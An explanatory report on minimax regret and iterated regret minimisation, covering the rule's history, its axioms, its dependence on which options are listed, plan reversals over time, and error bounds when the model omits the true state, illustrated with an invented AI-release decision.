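# Minimax regret and iterated regret minimisation when the model is wrong

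## What is minimax regret, and how can a model be wrong?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the result depends on unknown facts to which the chooser cannot assign trustworthy probabilities. The chooser lists the ways the world might be, works out how far each option would fall short of the best available result in each case (its regret), and takes the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The rule is appealing partly because nobody has to defend a probability. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, mention proposals to use it for siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences. Game theorists have extended the idea to several players as iterated regret minimisation, in which each player deletes every strategy that does not minimise maximum regret, and then all players repeat the process with the remaining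 strategies.

Both rules work from a model, which is somebody's list of possible states, options, payoffs and (in games) opponents. They therefore protect only against the worst case on that list. If the list is wrong, the rules still give an answer, but it may be bad advice.

### The rule

In the standard set-up, as Manski (2019) lays it out in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, a planner must pick one option from a set *C*. The outcome also depends on the state of the world, which the planner cannot control or see. The planner believes that the true state is in a set *S*. The number *w(c, s)* is the payoff of option *c* in state *s*, on whatever scale measures what the planner cares about.

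The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of the option chosen. It is zero for the best option in that state and can never be negative. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret over all the states considered, and minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_{c \in C}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \left[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

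The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The bracket measures how much better the planner could have done in state *s* than with option *c*. The middle "max" gives the largest such gap for option *c* across all states, and the "min" on the left selects the option whose largest gap is smallest. Manski describes the result as the choice that is uniformly nearest to optimal.

### Release, stage or withhold

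In this invented example, an AI developer has finished a system and can release it to everyone, stage the release (a few users first, more later) or withhold it. The developer recognises two states, one in which the system is sound and one in which it has a serious flaw that testing has missed. Payoffs are on a scale where withholding always scores 0.

| Option | Payoff if sound | Payoff if flawed | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed | Maximum regret |
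|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Stage | 70 | −10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

No option beats another in both states, so common sense alone does not settle the choice. If the system is sound, the best available payoff is 100, and staging falls 30 short of it. If the system is flawed, the best is 0, and staging falls 10 short. Staging therefore has a maximum regret of 30, compared with 60 and 100 for the other two options, so staging is the minimax regret choice. A developer who stages the release can say that no other option would have done more than 30 better in either state.

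By comparison, maximin chooses the option with the highest worst payoff. The worst payoffs are −60, −10 and 0, so it chooses withholding. Expected utility chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. With even odds on the two states, the averages are 20, 30 and 0, so it chooses staging, as minimax regret does.

That agreement depends partly on the even odds. If *p* is the probability that the system is sound, releasing has an expected payoff of 160*p* − 60, staging has 80*p* − 10, and withholding has 0. Maximising expected utility therefore means releasing when *p* is above 0.625, withholding when *p* is below 0.125, and staging in between. Minimising maximum regret means staging whatever *p* is, because the formula does not include *p*. People with good evidence about *p* will see that as a defect, but those with no evidence will probably see it as the reason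 to use the rule.

Minimax regret is more than a milder maximin, because it depends on the gaps between the options' payoffs in each state, while maximin depends only on each option's worst payoff. Suppose that the system is sound only if the underlying technique is easy to get right. If the system is sound, rivals then have it too, and a price war costs the developer 200 whichever option it takes. The payoffs in the sound state drop to −100, −130 and −200. Those are now the worst payoffs of the three options, so maximin switches from withholding to full release, even though no option affects the price war. The regrets stay the same, because subtracting 200 from every payoff in a state leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Anderson and Zachary similarly object to rules based only on the worst cost, arguing that one disaster scenario in which every option does badly can determine the choice,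 even if the choice makes almost no difference to how that disaster turns out.

### Where the rule came from

The statistician Abraham Wald spent the decade after 1938 rebuilding statistics as a theory of action under uncertainty. For cases in which the experimenter has no probabilities for the states, he proposed minimising the greatest possible loss. By "loss" he meant negative income, so his "minimax" rule is the same as maximising the lowest payoff, which this report calls maximin.

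Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and called the negative-income version "ultrapessimistic". He preferred to measure loss as the shortfall from what the person could have earned by knowing the true state. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had already reached the idea in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948), an article on how prices form when expectations are uncertain. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, credit the two men with introducing it independently. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) recalls that Wald, in conversation, called the new version Savage's invention. Savage adds that Wald had more than foreshadowed it, because the problems Wald regarded as typical were those in which the best available income is zero in every state, and in these the two versions coincide.

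Savage attacks the older version with the example of a ladder that may be dangerously defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit either way. Using it brings an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, you throw the ladder away, and Savage does not object to that by itself. You also throw it away under minimax regret if the only alternative is to climb it untested, because the maximum regret is 2 for throwing it away and 9 for climbing it. But Savage finds it absurd that under maximin you would still throw the ladder away however strongly tests suggested that it was sound, because any test that can err leaves some chance of injury.

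The release example has the same structure. Suppose an evaluation gives the right verdict 99 times in 100, whether the system is flawed or sound, and the developer's policy is to release the system if it passes and withhold it if it fails. If the system is flawed, this policy has an expected payoff of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 that withholding guarantees, so a developer following maximin would withhold the system whatever the evaluation showed. With payoffs like these, the same would be true of any imperfect safety test. The policy's expected regret is only 0.6 if the system is flawed and 1 if it is sound, compared with a regret of up to 30 from staging without the evaluation.

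Savage, like Wald, also allows the chooser to randomise. If the developer releases with probability one quarter and stages with probability three quarters, the expected regret is 22.5 in both states, which is lower than the maximum regret of 30 for staging outright. Few developers would want to defend a decision made at random, and the table covers only the three options without randomisation.

### Not knowing which, and leaving the truth off the list

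The developer in the example does not know whether the system is sound or flawed, and the rule is designed for that kind of uncertainty. If neither description fits the system, the developer has a different kind of problem.

Formenti's master's thesis on games, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), separates three kinds of uncertainty, following Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci (2016). Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the chooser has a single, fully specified set of probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several listed probability models is right, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the listed models is right.

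A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows the difference between risk and ambiguity. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red involves risk, since the chance of winning is known to be one third. A bet on black is ambiguous, since the chance could be anything from zero to two thirds, but the gambler can list every possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60, and one of them is correct. Now suppose that somebody has added a few green balls without telling anyone. None of the sixty-one combinations of black and yellow describes the urn any more, so a gambler who prepares for all of them has still left out the true one.

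Ambiguity and misspecification differ in what more evidence would do. As Formenti explains it, a person who faces only ambiguity accepts that enough of the right information would make their beliefs settle on some item on the list, while a person who fears misspecification does not commit to that. If the developer's system really is either sound or flawed in the way described, further testing should eventually show which. If neither description is right, further testing can make the developer steadily more confident of whichever one fits the results better.

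Decision theory has mostly assumed that the correct model is in the set the decision maker has posited. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) note that researchers following Wald often make this assumption, and they drop it. They compare the correct model to the Arabian phoenix in a libretto by Metastasio, which everyone says exists though nobody knows where it is.

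The model space contains the states that the agent includes in its calculation. The state space contains all the states that are in fact possible, and is the one to use when judging how good the decision was. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, call a prediction model misspecified when the true probabilities lie outside its model space. Here, misspecification more broadly means any mismatch between the agent's model and the world, whether a missing state or an error about payoffs, options, probabilities or opponents.

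### Five ways for the model to be wrong

Every model leaves things out, and many of the omissions do no harm. Suppose releasing a flawed system really causes a loss of 90, not the 60 in the developer's table. The maximum regret of releasing rises from 60 to 90, but the advice is still to stage the release. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who thought it inappropriate to worry about mice when there are tigers abroad. The errors below are, or can be, more serious.

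**A missing state.** Suppose the system has a third possible condition. It behaves well with a small group of users, but some of them extract something from it that nobody can take back. Releasing then has a payoff of −500, staging −300 and withholding 0. A developer who staged because staging had a maximum regret of 30 now has a regret of 300. If the developer had listed this state, the maximum regrets would have been 500 for releasing, 300 for staging and 100 for withholding, so minimax regret would have selected withholding. Conversely, if the developer lists this state but it cannot occur, the rule selects withholding when it would otherwise have selected staging.

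**Wrong payoffs.** The advice to stage depends heavily on the payoff of 70 for staging a sound system. If the true payoff is below 40, perhaps because customers will not wait, the maximum regret of staging exceeds 60 and the rule selects full release. A change in a commercial estimate can therefore reverse the safety advice, even when the danger of a flaw is the same.

A model can be wrong about the menu, the list of options the agent believes it can choose from. If the first users can copy the system and pass it on, staging is effectively a release and has the same payoffs. That leaves two options, releasing, with a maximum regret of 60, and withholding, with a maximum regret of 100. Minimax regret therefore selects releasing, while maximin still selects withholding. The menu can also be too short, as when nobody thinks of delaying for a month to run more tests. Adding or removing an option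 can change how the others rank, because regret measures every option against the best one listed.

**Wrong probabilities.** Maximising expected utility can lead to the wrong choice when the assumed probabilities are wrong. A developer who assumes even odds that the system is sound stages the release and expects a payoff of 30. If the true chance is one in ten, staging has an expected payoff of −2 and withholding would have been better. Many medical decisions have this structure. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that suggests considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 0.0166. Whether a patient is placed on the correct side of that threshold depends on the prediction model, and they think the models in common use are often misspecified.

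Minimax regret assigns no probabilities to the states, but it is often still exposed to wrong probabilities because the payoffs can depend on them. For example, the −60 for releasing a flawed system might be an average of −120 if criminals find the flaw and 0 if they do not, at even odds. If criminals are in fact nearly certain to find it, the payoff should be close to −120.

**Wrongly modelled opponents.** Halpern and Pass apply minimax regret to games by treating the other players' possible strategies as the states. This works as long as the list of strategies includes what the others will do. The developer might assume that a rival will keep to its own timetable. If the rival instead answers any staged release by rushing out a competing product, staging a sound system might be worth 30 instead of 70, which is enough to change the minimax regret choice to full release. Rivals and attackers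 respond to what they see, whereas weather does not respond to flood defences, or at least not quickly. Anderson and Zachary say that their analysis assumes the decision does not affect the scenarios, but they acknowledge that some planning decisions make the future they are based on more likely. Iterated regret minimisation adds an assumption about how the opponents reason, which can also be wrong.

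These categories overlap. The developer could describe the rushing rival as a wrong payoff or as a missing state, and the choice makes little difference to the arithmetic. It matters more when someone looks for the error, because checking a cost estimate is a different task from imagining a state that nobody has thought of.

### Other things that go by the name of regret

Researchers who study learning use the word for something related but distinct. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall of a learning agent over many rounds, measured against a stated benchmark. If the benchmark earns *b<sub>t</sub>* in round *t* and the learner earns *a<sub>t</sub>*, the cumulative regret after *T* rounds is

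$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (b_t - a_t)$$

Cumulative regret is often measured against the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose a developer ships a hundred updates, decides each time how widely to release the update, and earns 4,600 in total. If staging every update would have earned 5,000, and no other fixed policy would have earned more, the cumulative regret is 400, or 4 per update. A good learning method brings that average towards zero over the rounds. A learner can still have low cumulative regret after making one terrible choice early on. A decision about a single release has no later rounds in which to improve, and its regret is measured against the best option for the state that actually holds.

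The term "minimax regret" can be confusing because the learning literature uses it too. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026), for instance, uses it for sequential prediction, where the task is to assign a probability to the next observation given the previous ones, rather than to choose between releasing and withholding something.

The word "regret" also names a feeling. Halpern and Pass explain the rule by the thought "I wish I had chosen" the other act, which psychologists and economists have studied in its own right. Anderson and Zachary trace one line of this work, regret theory, to a 1982 paper by David Bell. According to the theory, people will give up some expected money to avoid finding out that another choice would have been better, though there is debate about how well the evidence supports this. The decision rule doesn't depend on any such psychology. Savage disliked the word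 "regret" for this reason. He found it "charged with emotion" and thought it tended to suggest that the person must eventually learn what the loss was. In the table, a developer that withholds a sound system has a regret of 100, even though it may well never learn of the loss.

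## What justifies the rule, and why does the list of options matter?

Minimax regret is most attractive to someone who has no evidence about how likely the states are and who could lose a lot by doing nothing. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, defends it with a problem that has an exact solution. An action gains *a* in one state and loses *b* in the other, inaction yields 0 in both, and the chooser can take the action at any scale between none and full. The developer in the release example would be in this position if it could release its system to any fraction *f* of its customers, gaining 100*f* if the system is sound and losing 60*f* if it is flawed.

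Under maximin the developer withholds the system, and it would do so even if a flaw could cost only 1. Hayashi complains that in practice this often amounts to advice to do nothing. Maximising expected utility nearly always leads to one of the extremes, releasing to everyone or to nobody, and either can be badly wrong. Under minimax regret, the developer compares a shortfall of *a*(1 − *f*) if the system is sound with a shortfall of *bf* if it is flawed. Raising *f* shrinks one and enlarges the other, so the larger of the two is as small as it can be when they are equal:

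$$f = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With a possible gain of 100 and a possible loss of 60, the developer releases to 62.5% of its customers and has a regret of 37.5 whether or not there is a flaw. If the possible loss were only 1, it would release to 99% of them. The scale of the release depends on the possible gain and loss, and the developer doesn't need to estimate the probability of a flaw.

Supplying even a harmless-looking probability can be awkward, because a small change in it can change which option has the highest expected utility. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Stopping to count the broken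 ones has a utility of 5,001 or −4,999, and going back for fresh cakes has a utility of 0 in both cases. At even odds, counting has the highest expected utility. If the chance of one broken cake is 51%, the robot should carry on, and if it is 49%, the robot should go back. Under minimax regret the robot counts, because counting has a maximum regret of 4,999 and the other two options have 10,000 each.

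Minimax regret also lets evidence affect the choice, unlike maximin in Savage's ladder example. But it is easy to pick examples that make a rule look good, so theorists have also looked for general principles that lead to minimax regret.

### What the axioms require

In this setting, an axiom is a condition on choices that a person can accept or reject before settling on a rule. A characterisation is a proof that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms. The mathematician John Milnor used this approach in *Games Against Nature* (1951) to study several rules for choosing without probabilities, and published his axioms in 1954. Puppe and Schlag restate them with some changes in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006).

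Maximin and minimax regret share six of these axioms. Within any one menu, the chooser can rank all the options without cycles. An option that is better in every state ranks higher. Rankings that hold along a sequence of gradually changing payoffs still hold at its limit. If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is no worse than either. The remaining two axioms express ignorance about the states. Under symmetry, the labels on the states make no difference, so the chooser cannot treat one state as more likely than another. Under column duplication, listing a state twice makes no difference.

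Expected utility cannot satisfy both symmetry and column duplication, because unequal probabilities violate the first and equal probabilities violate the second. Suppose the developer divided "flawed" into eight kinds of flaw with identical payoffs. With equal probabilities, the chance of a sound system would drop from one half to one ninth, and the best choice would switch from staging to withholding, although nobody had learned anything. The maximum regrets would stay at 60, 30 and 100.

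Two other axioms separate maximin from minimax regret. One is von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. It requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when there is a fixed chance that you will get a third prospect instead, whichever you chose. Suppose there is an even chance that a court will take the decision away from the developer, which then loses 200 if the system is sound and nothing if it is flawed. This affects every option equally, but the worst expected payoffs become −50 for releasing, −65 for staging and −100 for withholding, so maximin switches from withholding to releasing. The regrets all halve, so minimax regret still selects staging.

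The other axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the ranking of two options not depend on which other options are available. Minimax regret violates this axiom but satisfies a weaker condition, that adding an option does not change the ranking of the others unless the new option is uniquely best in some state.

| Rule | Symmetry and column duplication | Independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
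|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Breaks at least one | Keeps | Keeps |
| Maximin | Keeps both | Keeps only a weaker version | Keeps |
| Minimax regret | Keeps both | Keeps | Keeps only a weaker version |

Someone who has partial evidence about the states will not want full symmetry. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, axiomatises a family of rules that combine aversion to regret with judgements of likelihood. In one branch of the family, the chooser gives each state a probability *p(s)*, raises the regret *r(c, s)* of option *c* to a power *α*, and minimises

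$$\sum_{s \in S} p(s)\, r(c,s)^{\alpha}$$

When *α* is 1, this gives the same choices as expected utility. As *α* grows, the largest regret counts for more relative to the others, and in the limit the rule becomes minimax regret. Hayashi also showed that a rule in the wider family satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it is expected utility. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several such characterisations into one framework and treats violations of that axiom as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. On this view, a person whose choices change with the list of options does not trust any single set of probabilities.

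Puppe and Schlag show that the characterisation works only if the ranges of possible payoffs in the different states overlap. If everything that can happen in a good state is better than everything that can happen in a bad one, symmetry cannot be used to compare the two, and a person can accept all the axioms while ignoring one group of states entirely. The release table narrowly fails this test, since the best payoff if the system is flawed and the worst payoff if it is sound are both 0. Adding one more conceivable outcome would create the overlap, such as an insurance payment that left the developer in profit after a flaw. But when every outcome in some state is catastrophic, the axioms support minimax regret less than they seem to.

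### An option that nobody takes

Adding a fourth option to the release example shows how breaking independence of irrelevant alternatives can matter in practice. Suppose the developer could also release at full scale, putting the system into all its products at once, with a payoff of 140 if the system is sound and −200 if it is flawed.

| Option | Payoff if sound | Payoff if flawed | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed | Maximum regret |
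|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Stage | 70 | −10 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Full scale | 140 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Full scale has by far the largest maximum regret, so the rule does not select it, but adding it moves the choice from staging to ordinary release. The payoffs of staging and releasing have not changed, nor has anything the developer knows about the system. However, the best payoff in the sound state, against which regret is measured, has risen from 100 to 140. This counts against staging more because its payoff in that state was already further below the best. Maximin still selects withholding, and expected utility at even odds still selects staging.

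Suppose that full scale was never available, perhaps because the developer lacks the computing capacity. Among the options that exist, ordinary release has a maximum regret of 60, while staging has a maximum regret of 30. If the system is flawed, the developer loses 60 with ordinary release and would have lost only 10 by staging. Listing an unavailable option made the advice less cautious, even though the developer's states, payoffs and probabilities may all have been right.

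Any unavailable option that pays more than 130 if the system is sound has the same effect, as long as its own maximum regret is too large for the rule to select it. Whether it loses 200 or 200,000 if the system is flawed makes no difference to how the rule ranks the other options or which one it selects.

Mistakes about the list of options can also push the choice towards caution. The developer might wrongly believe that it could scrap the product and sell a repair tool, gaining 95 if the flaw exists and losing 100 if it does not. The maximum regrets would then be 155 for releasing, 105 for staging, 100 for withholding and 200 for the repair tool, so the rule would select withholding.

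Halpern and Leung's robot has the same problem. If it gets another option that doubles the gains and losses of carrying on, the maximum regret of counting the broken cakes rises from 4,999 to 14,999, while the maximum regret of carrying on stays at 10,000. The robot then carries on without counting, because of an option it does not choose.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of dependence in 1954. As Hayashi reports the argument, the final choice can depend on the order in which someone eliminates options. A committee that strikes out full scale before applying minimax regret will stage the release, while one that applies the rule to all four options will release the system, even though the two committees agree about every payoff and neither wants full scale. To exclude this, Chernoff proposed an axiom requiring that an option chosen from a long list still be chosen from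 any shorter list that contains it.

### Can dependence on the menu be defended?

Hayashi replies that whether a choice is wrong depends on what else the chooser could have done. If full scale really is available, staging the release of a sound system gives up 70 instead of 30, and a rule that ignored the added option would ignore this larger mistake. In the sliding-scale problem, if the developer can release at twice the previous maximum scale, doubling both the possible gain and the possible loss, minimax regret doubles the size of the release. A rule that set an intermediate scale regardless of the available options would leave that scale unchanged, and would now fall much further short if the system were sound.

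Letting an extra option change the choice is reasonable if falling short of the best available result matters in its own right. But staging brings in the same money, and a flaw injures users just as badly, whether or not the developer could have made a larger profit at full scale. Someone who cares only about what happens to people therefore has little reason to choose differently because full scale is an option.

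Falling short could matter in its own right if regret is painful. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models a person who suffers when a choice turns out worse than an alternative, and who may therefore prefer fewer options. Minimax regret leads to a similar preference if the developer judges menus by the smallest maximum regret they allow. Adding full scale as an option raises that figure from 30 to 60, so the developer would rather not have an option it could simply decline. This preference is understandable in a person choosing a restaurant, but harder to defend in a company or a regulator deciding what risks other people will bear.

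A menu can also carry information. If engineers propose a full-scale release, their confidence may suggest that the system is sturdier than the developer thought. The developer should then revise its payoffs or its view of which states are possible. The example keeps both fixed, so the defence does not apply.

People's own choices are open to a cruder menu effect that minimax regret avoids. Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, describe an experiment that offered people $6 or a good pen. Of 106 people, 36% took the pen. When the experimenters added an ugly second pen for another 115 people, 46% took the good one, although hardly anyone wanted the ugly one. Adding an option that is worse than another in every state never changes a minimax regret choice, because regret is measured against the best option in each state and such an option is never the best. But an option that looks very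 good in one state can change the choice, and people are probably most likely to list options of this kind by mistake. A manager who wanted ordinary release could even propose full scale, expecting it to be rejected, to steer the choice towards ordinary release.

The axioms provide a better defence. Given the other conditions, a chooser who wants to treat the states symmetrically and satisfy the independence axiom must let the preference between two options depend on which others are available. Keeping independence of irrelevant alternatives requires either maximin's pessimism or a set of probabilities. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, looked for a better trade-off by applying the rule repeatedly in statistical problems with one decision maker. Nordbrock lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have, and none of the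 common criteria has them all. The repeated version has all eight if the problem meets certain conditions, and Nordbrock's examples show that these conditions cannot simply be dropped.

There is a respectable argument for letting the choice depend on which options are available, but it doesn't cover options that don't exist. A developer using the rule could at least remove each doubtful option in turn and see whether the choice changes. Here, the developer would find that the case for ordinary release depends entirely on full scale being on the list.

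### Plans that do not last

Menus also change over time, often because of the chooser's own decisions. Suppose that full scale is available after all, but only if the developer reserves extra computing capacity by Friday. On Friday there are four options and minimax regret selects ordinary release, so the developer doesn't reserve the capacity. On Monday only three options are left, and the same rule selects staging. The developer has abandoned its plan without learning anything new, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

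In that case the change of mind happens to be toward caution, but in an example of Hayashi's it is away from caution. An investor can sell a stock now for a net gain of 0, or hold it and decide again after the price has moved. If the price rises in the first period, selling then gives a net gain of 5, and holding on gives 19 or 1. If it falls, selling then gives a loss of 7, and holding on gives a gain of 4 or a loss of 16. At the start, the plan with the smallest maximum regret, 11, is to hold the stock and sell it if the price falls.

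Then the price falls. Holding now has a maximum regret of 9, since in the worst case the investor loses 16 when selling would have lost 7. Selling has a maximum regret of 11, because the price might have recovered for a gain of 4. The investor therefore keeps the stock, despite having planned to sell. A developer that planned to withdraw a system after bad early reports could fail to withdraw it for the same reason.

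The reversal depends on which options the investor counts when measuring regret. By the second decision, the investor can no longer sell at the start. If the investor still includes that option, the best result after two falls is 0 instead of −7. Holding on then has a maximum regret of 16 and selling still has 11, so the investor sells as planned.

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) ask whether such forgone options should count. Their main example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. The payoffs below are invented to fit their conditions.

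| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The student plans to play today and study tomorrow. Tomorrow, if she compares only the two plans still open to her, studying has a maximum regret of 4 and playing has 3, so she plays again. If she also counts the plan of studying on both days, which she can no longer carry out, studying still has a maximum regret of 6 and playing 9, so she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that minimising regret never leads to a reversal if the chooser learns nothing new and keeps every original option in the comparison.

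They also show why a chooser who ignores forgone options cannot always stick to the best plan. Suppose two options remain. The first pays 1 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second pays 2.1 and 1. If the forgone option paid 3 and 0, the original plan was to take the second option. If it paid 0 and 3, the plan was to take the first. Someone who looks only at the remaining options sees the same choice in both cases, and so must break one of the two plans.

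When the chooser learns something along the way, keeping the forgone options is still necessary but may not be enough. Halpern and Leung give a version of the exam problem in which the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard, and abandons her plan whatever she finds out. To rule this out, her beliefs must also fit together so that she can calculate a plan's regret from its regrets after each thing she might learn.

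Many economists reject counting forgone options because they think a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Hayashi keeps to that principle and proves that full consistency over time then requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. For choosers who minimise regret, this in effect means going back to expected utility. The objection has some force in the release example. To keep to Friday's plan, the developer would have to keep counting full scale on Monday, even though it knows that option is impossible. It would then choose ordinary release over staging, as it did when the menu was wrong.

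Another approach is to expect the reversal and plan around it. A student who knows that she will play tomorrow if she plays today can rule out "play, then study" as unworkable. Studying on both days has a maximum regret of 8 and playing on both has 9, so she starts studying today. She gives up a plan with a maximum regret of 6 because she can't rely on herself to carry it out, and she would do better if she could commit to it in advance.

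## What does a regret guarantee promise when the truth is outside the model?

In the first example, a developer who stages the release can say that no other option would have done more than 30 better. That figure is the maximum regret over two states, sound and flawed, so the guarantee does not apply to any other state.

Manski describes the general problem of a planner who finds the state space *S* too large to work with and calculates with a simpler model space instead. He argues that we should still judge the planner's choice by its regret across *S*. A model can be useful whether its states could be true or are simplifications that nobody believes, as long as the choices it leads to do acceptably well across *S*. The same model may therefore be good enough for one decision and bad for another.

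This test depends on the planner's *S*, which is itself a list of the states somebody believes are possible. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and not with "unknown unknowns". The calculated maximum regret can be too low if *S* is smaller than is realistic, and too high if it is larger. A planner can check a simplified model against a fuller list, but not against states that nobody has thought of.

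### When the model is nearly right

Small errors do only limited damage. Let *t* be the true state, and suppose that the model contains a state *s* in which every option's payoff is within *e* of its payoff in *t*. The chosen option *c* then really pays at least *w(c, s)* − *e*, and the best option really pays at most *e* more than the best modelled payoff in *s*. Subtracting one from the other gives

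$$\max_{d \in C} w(d,t) - w(c,t)\ \le\ \left[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right] + 2e$$

The bracket is the regret of *c* in state *s*, which is at most the maximum regret of *c* in the model. The true regret is therefore at most that maximum plus 2*e*. If the payoffs in the release table could be wrong by up to 10, staging would have a true regret of at most 50. It would reach 50 if the system were sound and the true payoffs were 110 for releasing and 60 for staging.

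A single modelled state has to be close to the truth for all the options at once. Suppose the system is sound, but the cut-down version for the first users has a fault of its own. Releasing pays 100, as in the modelled sound state, staging pays −10, as in the modelled flawed state, and withholding pays 0, as in every state. Staging then has a regret of 110, even though each payoff appears in its option's row of the table.

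The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Leaving the earlier price war out of the model makes every payoff wrong by the same 200, which raises the bound for staging to 430 but doesn't change the regrets. Only errors in the differences between the options' payoffs affect regret, so the planner can subtract any error common to all the options before measuring *e*.

If every real state is within *e* of a modelled one and every modelled state is within *e* of a real one, the option chosen from the model has a maximum regret across the real states at most 4*e* above the lowest that any option could achieve. This is because the chosen option's maximum regret can be up to 2*e* higher in the world than in the model, and the maximum regret of the option that is best in the world can be up to 2*e* higher in the model than in the world.

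The same reasoning applies to computer approximations. A quantity such as a success rate can take infinitely many values, so a program usually checks only a grid of them. Manski points out that the computed maximum regret therefore never exceeds the true maximum and may be below it. If payoffs change gradually between grid points, the shortfall is small and a finer grid reduces it.

*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) deals with another computing error. Its algorithm starts with equal weights on a set of candidate rules and finds the state in which this mixture does worst. It then cuts the weights of the rules that do badly in that state, repeats the process many times and averages the mixtures. For *I* rules with expected losses between 0 and *M*, 2*M*² ln(*I*)/*ε*² rounds are enough to come within *ε* of the smallest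 possible maximum loss. With three rules, *M* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, that is about 22,000 rounds. But each round searches only the states in the model, so more rounds reduce *ε* without changing *e*.

### A catastrophe left off the list

Suppose the developer has left out a state in which someone uses the system to cause a disaster. The payoffs in that state would be −1,000 for releasing, −200 for staging and 0 for withholding.

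| Option | Maximum regret in the model | Payoff in the catastrophe | Regret in the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stage | 30 | −200 | 200 |
| Withhold | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under the model, staging would fall at most 30 short of the best option. It actually falls 200 short, even though the developer's arithmetic was correct. The best choice turns out to be withholding, which had the worst guarantee of the three.

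The 2*e* bound still holds, but it is useless here. The closest modelled state is the flawed one, where releasing has a payoff of −60, compared with −1,000 in the true state. That makes *e* 940 and the bound 1,910. Subtracting a common error first lowers the bound to 970, which is not much more useful. To calculate either bound, the developer would already have to know about the catastrophe. If the losses were a thousand times larger, the maximum regret for staging in the model would still be 30. No number calculated from the model alone can limit the regret in a state that is far from everything in it. Researchers who study robust decisions widen the model to include nearby alternatives, but this helps only if the widened model includes the missing state.

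A developer following maximin would have withheld the system and avoided the disaster, but partly by luck, because withholding was also safe in the omitted state. In a different omitted state, the system might be the only defence against an attack, and withholding it might have a payoff of −1,000. The modelled worst payoff of 0 for withholding would then be as misleading as the 30 for staging.

### Acting as if the estimate were true

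Planners often use data to pick a single state and ignore the others, which Manski calls as-if optimisation. They specify a model, estimate its unknown quantities, and choose the option that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. Econometricians often defend this practice by citing theorems that the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows. But those theorems assume that the model is correct, and they don't establish how well the choice performs with the planner's actual sample.

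One of Manski's examples is predicting an outcome that is either 0 or 1, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The regret of a prediction method is then its average squared distance from the true population average. Suppose a survey samples 100 people and about half don't respond. An as-if forecaster assumes that the missing people resemble the others and predicts the average of the observed outcomes. A more careful forecaster allows the average among the missing people to be anything from 0 to 1, and predicts the midpoint of the resulting range for the population average. If the observed average is 0.8 and exactly half the outcomes are missing, the as-if prediction is 0.8 and the midpoint is 0.65.

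With a sample of 100 people, Manski computed a maximum regret of 0.2404 for the as-if method and 0.0620 for the midpoint. Maximum regret barely changes with a sample of 25, where the figures are 0.2407 and 0.0658. The as-if method does worst when everyone who responds has outcome 1 and everyone else has outcome 0. The true average is then one half, the prediction is 1 and the squared error is 0.25. The computed 0.2404 is slightly lower because the grid of states used in the computation missed this worst state.

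The as-if method does well when the missing people resemble the others. It then has only sampling error, and its regret is at most about 0.005, while the midpoint can still be off by a quarter. If the rates of outcome 1 in the two groups differ by no more than one half, the as-if method's maximum regret is 0.0673, close to the midpoint's 0.0620. A forecaster with good reason to believe that the groups are alike would be right to use the as-if method, but that reason cannot come from the data.

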